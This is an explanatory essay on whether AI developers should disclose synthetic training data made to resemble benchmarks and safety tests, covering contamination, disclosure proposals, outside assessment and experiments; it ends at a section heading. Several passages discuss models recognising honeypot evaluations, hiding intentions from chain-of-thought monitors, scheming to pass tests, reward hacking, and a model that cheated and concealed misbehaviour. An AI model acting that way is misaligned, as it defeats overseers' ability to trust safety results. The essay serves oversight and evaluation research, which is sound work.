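# Should AI developers disclose synthetic training data made to resemble evaluations?

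## What lookalike training data is and how it comes about

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text. Their developers test what a model can do and how it behaves, and publish the scores when they release it. Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model or another program. Some of this text is lookalike data, which closely imitates the items in an evaluation without copying them. Some researchers call it "benchmark-adjacent data", and using it to chase scores has become known as "benchmaxxing".

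### Tests, scores and stages of training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school maths word problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or has dangerous abilities. Some safety evaluations use honeypot scenarios, which are staged situations that give the model a chance to misbehave. A model may recognise that a scenario is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers report the results of both benchmarks and safety evaluations in a system card, also called a model card, which covers a model's training, tests and risks.

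A model's score on GSM8K matters because it suggests how well the model will solve other problems. For that, the test must be held out, meaning that the developer keeps its items out of training. If the items are a fair sample of the problems people will pose, and the model has never seen them, the share it gets right estimates the share it will get right on new problems of the same kind. If the model has seen them, it may have stored the answers. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, calls performance on the training set "almost meaningless" for this reason. The guide says that a test set should not overlap with the training set and should represent the wider population of cases. Lookalike data meets the no-overlap condition, but it makes the score a less reliable estimate of how the model will do on new problems.

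Contamination occurs when training data contains test items or material that reveals them. Decontamination means searching for such items and removing them. Train-test overlap is a broader term for how much a model's training data and test data coincide.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good answers, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Barber and Denain describe the next stage, reinforcement learning in task environments, in a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The model attempts a task inside an environment, such as a simulated computer with files and a command line. An automatic grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scores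 to update the model.

Lookalike data can enter at any stage of training, and its form varies by stage. A word problem, for example, can appear in a pretraining document or as a fine-tuning prompt with a worked solution. In reinforcement learning, it may consist of a question and a checker for the right number, without a written solution.

### A ladder of closeness

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented item:

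> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?

The answer is 4 × 12 − 9 = 39. Training data can resemble the item to very different degrees.

| Closeness to the test item | What the training data contains | Lookalike data? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The problem above, word for word, perhaps with other line breaks | No, it is a copy |
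| Paraphrase | "Pencils come 12 to a box. Maya buys 4 boxes and hands her brother 9 pencils. How many does she keep?" | Yes |
| Semantic duplicate | "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 9 rolls before noon. How many rolls remain?" | Yes |
| New instance from the same template | "Omar buys 7 boxes of crayons. Each box holds 15 crayons. He gives 20 crayons to his sister. How many crayons does he have left?" | Yes |
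| Same task format, other content | "A tank holds 90 litres. A third leaks out on Monday and 15 litres on Tuesday. How many litres are left?" | Yes, where the benchmark supplied the pattern |
| Same subject only | A textbook page on multiplying two-digit numbers | No |

The terms for the upper part of the ladder come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item verbatim, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but shares the test item's logical core, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Soft contamination is training on semantic duplicates.

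By that definition, a paraphrase is the closest kind of semantic duplicate. The problem about Omar's crayons arguably qualifies too, since a child who can solve it can also solve the one about pencils. The table lists the three separately because making a paraphrase requires the test item itself, while making a template requires only the item's pattern.

It also matters which problem contains the other. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to label pairs of programming problems, and counted a harder training problem as a duplicate if solving it would also solve the test item. In the pencil case, a problem that goes on to ask what Maya earns by selling her remaining pencils at 2 coins each would count, because the solver has to find the 39 first. A problem that asks only for the number of pencils in 4 boxes would not. These judgements are hard to make reliably. For competitive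 programming problems, the model missed 30.4% of the pairs in which human annotators saw a harder training problem that covered the test problem.

Lookalike data and soft contamination only partly overlap. A programmer who posts a function for flattening a nested list has unintentionally written a semantic duplicate of an item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. That post can contaminate a training set, but it isn't lookalike data because it is ordinary human writing. Lookalike data also includes items further down the ladder, like the leaking tank, that don't duplicate any benchmark item.

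Other researchers also distinguish lookalike data from the test set itself. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, use "benchmaxxing" to mean training on synthetic, benchmark-adjacent data that does not contain the test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reserves the word "benchleaking" for cases where the test examples themselves enter training.

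The lower boundary is vaguer. The textbook page would exist even if nobody had written the benchmark, but the tank problem might not. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that a new evaluation differs enough from one in the training set if connecting the two is harder than completing the new one. This rule makes sense for difficult tests but gives an odd result for the pencil problem. A capable model can do the sum more easily than it can connect the problem to almost any other, so even the baker's rolls might count as different enough.

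Training data can also reflect an evaluation's scoring rule, and comparing training items with test items does not detect this. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports such a case for Korean dialects. The program that wrote the training sentences used the same list of dialect features that the benchmark used for scoring, so the measured result rose although no test item leaked.

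The same ladder applies to safety evaluations. In a hypothetical honeypot, an assistant at a shipping firm learns that a manager plans to replace it, then finds an embarrassing email from that manager. The same story set in a hospital would be a semantic duplicate. A training set of workplace stories in which an assistant finds leverage over someone and doesn't use it would share the format.

### Deliberate routes

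The most direct method is to show a model some benchmark items and ask for more. Many benchmarks include a public training portion alongside the test portion, and imitating the training portion has been open practice for years. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a mainstream way to improve mathematical reasoning. One of its examples is MetaMath, a dataset of rewritten questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. MetaMath's techniques include rephrasing and backward reasoning, which supplies the answer and hides a number in the question. Backward reasoning would turn the Maya problem into "Maya bought 4 boxes of pencils, gave away 9 pencils and has 39 left. How many pencils does a box hold?"

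Nothing technical prevents a developer from using the test portion in the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues did so to create material for their experiments. With instructions that fit on a page, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for five paraphrases of each MBPP item, with completely different wording but exactly the same meaning. They also asked it for new solutions, which they checked against the benchmark's test cases.

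Developers can make lookalike data from just a description of the test. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs, and it defines 25 types of constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started with 33 handwritten example instructions, one or two for each type. It then gave GPT-4o one example at a time and asked for a new instruction, adding a persona such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" to keep the output varied. This produced 29,980 training pairs covering all 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model later scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on a successor with other constraints, though the successor may also simply be harder.

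Developers can also select existing text for its likeness to a benchmark. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers working at Apple turned benchmark examples and 10 million web documents into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. They scored each document by how highly it ranked for its best-matching benchmark example. They then trained a fast classifier to predict those scores and used it to select the top tenth of the full pool. The benchmark examples came almost entirely from the benchmarks' training portions, and the researchers removed overlaps with the test sets. The selected documents were web text, so they are not lookalike data in the strict sense, but the same method would work on a synthetic pool.

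Selection also happens less openly. Developers adjust their data, check benchmark scores and adjust again, so the benchmarks shape the data even if nobody measures how closely the data resembles them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) includes the pretraining mixtures of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among its examples of this.

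For models that act as agents, the equivalent of a word problem is a whole task environment, which developers may build or buy. Barber and Denain describe coding tasks in which a model must fix a bug until the tests pass, much as in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The company Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. An employee of a startup that supplies environments for both training and benchmarking said that requests for training environments outnumber the others perhaps 10 to 20 times. Sellers do not always learn how customers use the environments, and a developer that buys in bulk may receive tasks modelled on a benchmark without having requested that.

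#### A documented case: Terminal-Bench

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how NVIDIA researchers built such tasks to improve models at command-line work. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each benchmark task is a folder with a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment with the necessary files), tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution.

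The researchers made part of the training data by taking 163,000 maths prompts, 35,000 coding prompts and 32,000 software-repair prompts from existing datasets and putting them into the prompt template of Terminus 2, the agent program they also used to run the benchmark. This step needed no language model.

For the rest, a language model wrote new tasks. Sometimes it adapted a seed problem, such as one from scientific computing, by adding input files, required output locations and tests. Sometimes it combined basic skills, typically three to five per task, from lists covering nine domains such as debugging and security. The new tasks have the same file structure as Terminal-Bench but lack reference solutions. Agents then attempted the tasks, and the records of their attempts, after decontamination and filtering, became fine-tuning data for three Qwen3 models. The largest model's score on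 Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%.

On the ladder, this is the same task format with other content, because the seeds came from other sources and the model was prompted to invent new scenarios. Part of the gain may well come from real command-line skill and part may come from practice with the format, and a Terminal-Bench score alone cannot separate them. Pi and colleagues released most of the synthetic data and observed that the training data strategies behind the leading terminal agents "remain largely undisclosed".

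*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a similar pipeline that produced thousands of terminal environments. Its seeds came from real software engineering and computer-use scenarios, but the finished tasks have the familiar format of a description, a container and test scripts. This could be imitation of a benchmark or just a sensible way to package a task, and similar doubts will arise about much other agent training data.

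### The accidental route

Lookalike data can also arise unintentionally. If the model that writes the synthetic data (the generator) was itself trained on a benchmark, a developer who asks it for "a grade-school maths problem" may get back something very close to a test item.

Some models have memorized large parts of benchmarks. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers let four public base models (models that have only been pretrained) keep writing after they answered a test question, then searched the output for other test items, with answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test items this way, against 0.8% to 5.1% for the other three. A model that can recite a benchmark would probably also put some of its items into training data it generated, though the researchers did not test this. Liu and colleagues had already warned in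 2024 that synthetic data might include rephrased benchmark items, which word-matching filters miss.

Developers also inherit the problem from each other's datasets. In its survey of earlier work, *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists datasets derived from benchmarks as an indirect source of contamination, which can occur without any exact match. The Tulu 3 team removed material from Evol CodeAlpaca, a public synthetic coding dataset, because it overlapped with the coding benchmark HumanEval, and from three other datasets that overlapped with the team's safety tests.

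Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they studied is "likely accidental", and add that synthetic data pipelines now often create semantic duplicates on purpose. The finished text can look the same in both cases. The difference matters for disclosure because a developer knows about a pipeline it designed around a benchmark, but knows about accidental resemblance only if it has checked for it.

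### Legitimacy, distortion and disclosure

Arguments about lookalike data often mix up three questions: whether the practice is legitimate, whether it distorts the score, and whether developers must disclose it. Answering one does not settle the others.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that "training on the test task" is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data. They use the term for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. A company that sells a homework tutor, for example, has good reason to train it on thousands of pencil problems. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this point against their own work. They suggest that AI development may now aim to bring every common task inside the training data, in which case performance far from that data matters less.

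Training on the test task is a legitimate practice, but the main finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is that it confounds comparisons, because one model may outscore another only through more practice at that kind of test. The usual check is a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability that the training data did not imitate. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it reaches unseen items of the original benchmark but not the control. Conversely, a developer that trains on a single test item out of a thousand breaks a rule that everyone accepts but hardly changes its score.

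The need for disclosure also depends on who relies on the score and what they would do differently if they knew about the lookalike data. Spiesberger and colleagues hold that developers may have good reasons to give up the strict separation of training and test data, but that they should then say so explicitly. A parent who tries a homework tutor on tonight's exercises doesn't need to be told. A regulator who reads in a system card that a model passed its honeypot scenarios has no comparable way to check, and cannot tell from the result alone whether the model was trained on near-copies of them.

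## The main views on disclosure

Most published arguments about disclosure address related problems, such as copied test items, audits of training runs and benchmark design. Four views are relevant to synthetic data that resembles a test. Some researchers want developers to publish the overlap between training and test data with every score. Others treat practice on a test's task as ordinary training that needs no special disclosure. Some evaluators want developers to show their training data to outside assessors but not to the public. Other researchers would rather change the tests than enforce rules about the data. The arguments for these views often need an extra step to apply to lookalike data, and their proponents have not always supplied it.

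### Publish it with every score

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for public disclosure. It argues that any developer that publishes results on a public test should either release its training data or report how much of the test appears in it. The paper covers the test data itself, not synthetic data made to resemble it.

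Their first premise, which is also the reason for held-out tests, is that a test score is poor evidence of how a model will do on new problems if the model was trained on the test problems. OpenAI reported a leading result for its GPT-4 model on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and said there was no contamination. In a later outside check, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, so the original result was a very poor guide to its performance on new problems.

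The next premise is that outsiders cannot find out for themselves. Benchmark designers used to choose the training and test data together, so everyone could see that the two were separate. Now the developer chooses the training data and often keeps it private, while someone else writes the test and often posts it online. Test items can reach the training data through web scraping, public sources that the test drew on, or prompts that the developer stores when people run the test on its models. Researchers can probe a model for memorized items, but their methods depend on assumptions about how often an item appeared or how the developer trained the model. A developer could also fine-tune its model to avoid revealing what it has seen.

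The developer has the data and decides which benchmarks to advertise, so Zhang and colleagues ask it for figures on those benchmarks only, by whatever method it prefers. They compare this disclosure to statisticians' norm of publishing confidence intervals with their results. Of the 30 developers they examined, 9 had released enough information for readers to put the scores in context.

Supporters of disclosure also argue that it would make developers' results easier to trust. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Outsiders could not reliably settle the matter without the training data, and disputes like this can drag on whether or not anyone cheated.

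#### From copied items to lookalike data

Zhang and colleagues come close to including lookalike data. They write that they are "fundamentally interested in measuring the amount of generalization", not string matches as such, and that the idea of overlap could extend to whole tasks or domains. They raise this extension only as a possibility, and some parts of their argument apply to it better than others.

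A score serves the same purpose whether a model trained on copied test items or on imitations of them, but outsiders have more trouble detecting imitations. A model that memorized a test item may recite it when prompted, whereas one that practised on thousands of imitations may have no test item to recite. It is less certain that training on imitations makes the score misleading. GPT-4's success on old Codeforces problems did not carry over to new ones, but a model that has practised on 30,000 invented word problems may have become better at word problems. The claim that the score misleads therefore needs experimental support that it did not need for copied items.

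Resemblance is also harder to report than copying. A developer can count copied items, but resemblance is a matter of degree, so the share of a training set that resembles GSM8K depends on where the developer draws the line. A developer that imitated a benchmark on purpose can avoid this problem by describing what it did, as the Tulu 3 team did when it explained how it covered IFEval's 25 types of constraint. If the resemblance is accidental, the developer has to search for it first.

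Developers can feasibly check the smaller datasets used late in training for overlap with evaluations. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. That makes about five million possible pairs. The comparison uses exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It targets reuse and close paraphrase, so a new task that shares only Terminal-Bench's format would presumably pass.

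Pretraining data takes much more work to compare. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100s, a type of AI chip, to turn 260 gigabytes of text into vectors for comparison. The text included all the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but only 1% of its pretraining data. A large developer could process far more, though it might still have to report on a sample.

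The case for public disclosure applies best to data that a developer made with a benchmark in mind. When the resemblance is unintentional, the case supports requiring developers to search for it and explain how they searched. This requirement is vaguer and easier to meet superficially.

#### Safety results

One concern is that training a model on imitations of a safety test may change whether it recognises the test, as well as how it behaves. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises this in passing. Through a technical error, Anthropic had exposed the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Such training may teach a model to keep bad intentions out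 of its written reasoning, where overseers would look for them. The post lists other ways a developer could mislead itself, including training on honeypots or on superficially similar examples, which might make a model more aware of evaluations.

The post thanks Anthropic for reporting the error publicly, because this allowed outside scrutiny. Its reasoning suggests a disclosure rule for lookalike data, since outsiders can only criticise a safety claim if they know the facts about training that might undermine it. The post does not propose such a rule.

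In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a related criticism of a process described in a system card. The developer ran the same safety tests on many snapshots of a model and used the results to steer training towards a pass. This process leads to a released model that mostly passes its tests, so passing is no longer clear evidence of good values, since other kinds of model would pass too. The criticism applies even if no training item looks like a test item, and nostalgebraist could make it only because the developer had described the process.

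#### Two objections to publishing

One objection is that the published figures would be too inconsistent to use, because developers match different lengths of text, apply different thresholds and count different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues concede this, and add that a developer may not keep good records of what went into each stage. They reply that methods will improve once reporting becomes normal. That may be optimistic, since they had already tried to get developers to adopt a shared protocol, and it did not spread because developers lacked incentives to use it.

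The other objection is that disclosure penalizes honest developers. Spiesberger and colleagues could find near-copies of test items in Olmo 3's training data because the Allen Institute publishes that data. They warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, and that readers who did so would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against requiring it of every developer, because secretive developers would then no longer look cleaner than the rest.

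### Treat it as ordinary training

Many people see nothing wrong with training on synthetic data made to resemble evaluations, and don't expect developers to disclose it. They see it much as they would a driving instructor taking a learner round the roads near the test centre, which nobody expects to be noted on the licence.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the researchers' version of this defence. Much research aims to narrow the gap that pretraining leaves between predicting text and answering questions, and they ask, "Why shouldn't training be informed by knowledge about the downstream test tasks?" They start from the premise that the practice is "acceptable–or, at least, unavoidable".

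The first defence is that the practice is acceptable if it makes the model better at what people want from it, as with the homework tutor. Training data for a task will naturally look like a well-made benchmark of that task. The second defence is that the practice is unavoidable if any developer that checks benchmark scores while choosing its data lets the benchmarks shape that data. A disclosure duty would then apply to every model, and every developer could satisfy it with the same uninformative sentence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it is probably the best practical argument on this side.

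Some research terminology also fits this view. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) includes comparison models in its experiments on contaminated pretraining that are trained on other text from the same domain as the test. It labels this condition "not contamination" and gives the same label to fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training portion. By that usage, a developer that imitates the training portion of GSM8K has no contamination to report. However, these labels describe experimental conditions and weren't meant to settle what developers should disclose.

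A more ambitious version of the view casts doubt on the need for held-out testing. The usual reason for such testing is that a model should cope with problems unlike those it trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. As an objection to their own work, Spiesberger and colleagues raise the alternative of training on every common task, which would make this kind of generalization less important. They allow that current models may be useful even if their generalization is largely shallow.

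They call the objection valid and ask developers to be open about the change. But they reply that even a model that fills the gaps between its training examples perfectly may not be equivalent in practice to one that generalizes beyond them. Suppose two coding agents score the same on a benchmark of bugs in popular software, but one practised on thousands of similar bugs and the other is simply a good programmer. A customer with popular software may not care which it buys. But a bank whose systems run on an in-house language that appears in nobody's training data should care a lot, and it can't use the benchmark to choose between them.

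The finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also counts against the inference that a legitimate practice needs no disclosure. When they gave older and newer models the same training on the test task, the newer models' advantage disappeared. A reader comparing the original scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion, although no developer had broken a rule. Zhang and colleagues say that overlap is "not necessarily a negative" and avoid the word "contamination" partly for that reason. Despite their titles, both papers accept that the practice can be fine, and reporting it need not be an admission of wrongdoing.

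The objection that disclosures would be uninformative is strongest against a duty with no threshold, since almost every developer could truthfully say "Benchmarks informed our data choices." A developer could also disclose something more specific, such as that it generated 30,000 prompts from IFEval's list of constraints for use in fine-tuning, which would be false of most models.

Another objection is that requiring disclosure of this data alone can seem arbitrary, because developers also keep private other things that raise scores, such as how they filter web text and how much computing power they use. Supporters of disclosure reply that better filtering normally raises a score by making the model better, whereas training on imitations of a test may raise the score without improving the model. The objection would be fair if experiments showed that gains from this kind of data usually carry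 over to other tests of the same ability.

### Tell outside assessors but not the public

Developers treat their training methods as trade secrets, and some evaluators think outsiders can get the assurance they need without developers publishing those methods. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* develops this view most fully. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while hiding intentions or abilities.

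One argument for independent assessment is that a model skilled at hiding its goals might pass every test run on it after training, so evidence of scheming has to come from the training itself. Developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that does not show in the product. If they looked and found nothing, outsiders would have no reason to believe them, because the supporting evidence is too sensitive to publish. An independent assessor could read that evidence and report only the conclusion.

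Two of the forms of access that Apollo Research proposes could help assessors find lookalike data, though Apollo does not discuss such data separately. In a data inspection, the assessor examines fine-tuning sets and reinforcement learning environments, which could reveal near-copies of a honeypot. In the most restricted version, the assessor has no direct access to the data and instead sends the developer instructions for a grading model, which the developer runs before returning the scores. Apollo suggests using this method to search for signs of scheming, but the grading model could also be instructed to check whether a training item resembles a particular safety test.

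In a process review, the developer hands over a record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response. This might catch cases that a search for similar items would miss. For example, a developer may see a model fail a honeypot, then try to suppress the behaviour by training the model on stories that look nothing like the honeypot. Apollo Research grants that each such repair can be reasonable, but is concerned that many of them together amount to optimising the model against the developer's own warning signs.

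On this account, training data is a trade secret valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by letting assessors analyse it on the developer's own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. Other trade secrets can be stated in a sentence, such as where the developer gets its reinforcement learning data, and developers usually protect these with non-disclosure agreements. The fact that a model was trained on imitations of Terminal-Bench could also be stated in a sentence, but a rival would probably gain little from learning it, because NVIDIA's researchers have already published a detailed method for making such data. How a developer makes the data good is probably more valuable, and a disclosure could leave that out.

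#### Could publication help others game the tests?

A second reason for keeping quiet is that a public description of lookalike data might serve as a recipe. Apollo Research does not make this argument. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about Anthropic research, offers some support for a version of it. In that research, models trained on text describing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became more prone to it, even when the text contained only abstract statements, such as that Claude often does it. Later stages of training can reduce the effect, and the post acknowledges that secrecy also has drawbacks.

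A detailed public account of a honeypot and the synthetic data made to resemble it could end up in the training data of later models and help them recognise honeypots. This is a reason to withhold the scenarios themselves, but it hardly applies to disclosing that a developer trained on such data, or to a benchmark like GSM8K, whose items are already public.

#### How it has worked so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried parts of this approach. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public could not judge the checklist for itself because METR redacted some of its details and wording from the published evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions and said they did not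 affect the conclusions.

METR (2026) explains in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol why testing finished models is not enough. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had caught and reported this. Later models that misbehaved much less might be better behaved, or training might have taught them to avoid detection. METR writes that telling these two possibilities apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes to examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Training on lookalike safety tests would be an obvious thing to ask about.

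The weak point of sharing information confidentially with assessors is their independence, as METR openly acknowledges. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to share technical details with assessors who will not pass them on, and reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential material. It made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

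One remedy is for the assessor to say publicly whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR accepts no payment for the work, and its word is more credible than a developer's assurance about itself.

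Developers have endorsed outside assessment in general terms. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what the company thinks such assessments should disclose. The list covers the system tested, its tools and test setup, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. It does not mention training data, although a check on the results could include a search for overlap between that data and the evaluation.

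Confidential assessment suits safety results better than ordinary benchmark scores. If an assessor concludes that a model's honeypot results are sound, a regulator or safety institute can act on that conclusion. A small firm choosing between two coding models has no assessor, and nobody is likely to appoint one to check a single Terminal-Bench score, so confidential disclosure helps the firm little more than no disclosure would.

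### Change the tests instead

If training data will always grow more like the tests, the people who write tests could try to make the resemblance harmless. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose correcting for training on the test task instead of "scrambling to detect and disallow" it.

#### Hidden and refreshed items

The simplest change is to publish a few test items and keep the rest secret so that developers cannot copy them. Zhang and colleagues see value in this but note that the public must then trust that the organisation holding the hidden items has made a valid test, unless it shares them with a third party.

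Lookalike data poses a more basic difficulty because a benchmark's published items reveal the pattern, and its hidden items share the same format and topics. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that developers may concentrate on the topics that benchmarks cover most or, in the worst case, adjust training directly against a benchmark. In one experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, a model trained on near-copies of half a benchmark improved about as much on the half it had never seen, so hidden items would not have exposed the training.

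Another option is to replace the items regularly, as the benchmark LiveBench does. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are continuously refreshed or that draw items at random from a growing pool, because training data is less likely to duplicate them. But refreshing costs money, and Zhang and colleagues add that it makes progress hard to measure, because scores from different years come from different questions. New items also help against imitation only if they differ in kind, since changing the numbers in the pencil problem would make no difference to a model that has practised the template.

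Benchmark designers can also mark their files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter the files out of training data. This doesn't filter out lookalike data, which would not normally contain the string.

#### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark Epoch maintains that consists of unsolved research problems in mathematics. No developer can train on the answers, because nobody has them. A solution is also useful however the model found it, so the model's training history matters much less. This avoids the problem about as completely as a test can. But it works only for tasks that are this difficult and whose results people can check, and there is no equivalent for honeypots. A model that behaves well in a honeypot produces nothing of independent value, so the result matters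 only as a sign of what the model would do elsewhere.

#### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. Once every model has trained enough on the task, extra training no longer gives any of them an advantage. Developers then don't have to disclose anything, and nobody has to decide when training data is too similar to an evaluation.

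The proposal has limits, several of which its proponents acknowledge. The evaluator has to pay for the fine-tuning, and enough practice material may be expensive or may not exist. If one developer has data for the task that nobody else can get, the correction may fall short. The evaluator must also be able to fine-tune each model, which is straightforward when the weights are public but requires the developer's permission when they are not.

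Safety tests raise another problem, which the proposal was not designed to address. An arithmetic test is still meaningful if models practise arithmetic first, but if evaluators trained every model on honeypots before a honeypot test, all the models might learn to recognise the scenario, which would make their results equally uninformative. Hiding test items is not much better when a developer writes its own honeypots, because it can't hide them from the people who choose its training data unless it separates them from the team that writes the honeypots.

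#### A second test

Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend that anyone reporting a benchmark result include a result from a control benchmark in the same field. The model has to score well above chance on the control, or a flat result means little.

Reporting a benchmark score beside a control score takes little effort and measures what readers want to know, but the control works only if the training data did not imitate it too. If a developer made lookalike data for the ten best-known coding benchmarks, its scores on any two it reported side by side would both rise. To choose a proper control, an evaluator needs to know which tests the developer imitated. Better tests therefore reduce the need for disclosure but don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues take roughly this view, regarding private tests, new tests and overlap reports as checks on one another.

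### The questions that divide the views

A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone could want public disclosure for coding benchmarks, confidential assessment for honeypots, and no duty at all for pretraining data that resembles evaluations by accident. The strength of each view depends largely on four factual and practical questions.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
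|---|---|---|
| Does lookalike data raise capability scores without raising the ability? | Readers need to know about it, or evaluators need to correct for it | Scores keep their ordinary meaning, and the case for treating it as ordinary training is strong |
| Does training on lookalike safety tests make a model appear safer than it is? | Someone outside the developer has to know before relying on the result, even if the public does not | A pass reflects better behaviour, and such training is simply safety training |
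| Can outsiders detect lookalike data without being told? | A disclosure duty adds little beyond saving them the effort | Only the developer can supply the information, and others need some way to verify it |
| Can anyone draw a workable line around what counts? | Developers can comply, and a regulator can tell when they have not | A duty covers nearly all training data or almost none, which leaves case-by-case assessment and better tests |

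## Does lookalike data raise scores without raising ability?

In some experiments, lookalike data substantially raises a model's score on the benchmark it resembles but barely changes its score on a control benchmark. In others, the control score rises too, which suggests that the model has learned something more general. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the model's scores on both benchmarks with those of a similar model trained without the data. Good controls are hard to find, and several of the experiments have poor ones.

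### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark into two halves, "seen" and "unseen", and trained a model on copies or rewordings of the seen items. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. If only the score on the seen half improves, the model has probably memorized answers. If both scores improve, it has learned something about this kind of item, and a control benchmark helps show whether it has learned anything more general.

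The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning by default. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked reasoning for each training item, then trained Olmo on the questions and reasoning together. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives accuracy in percent. The control is TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

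| Benchmark and training data | Before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 36.9 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
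| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

#### MuSR

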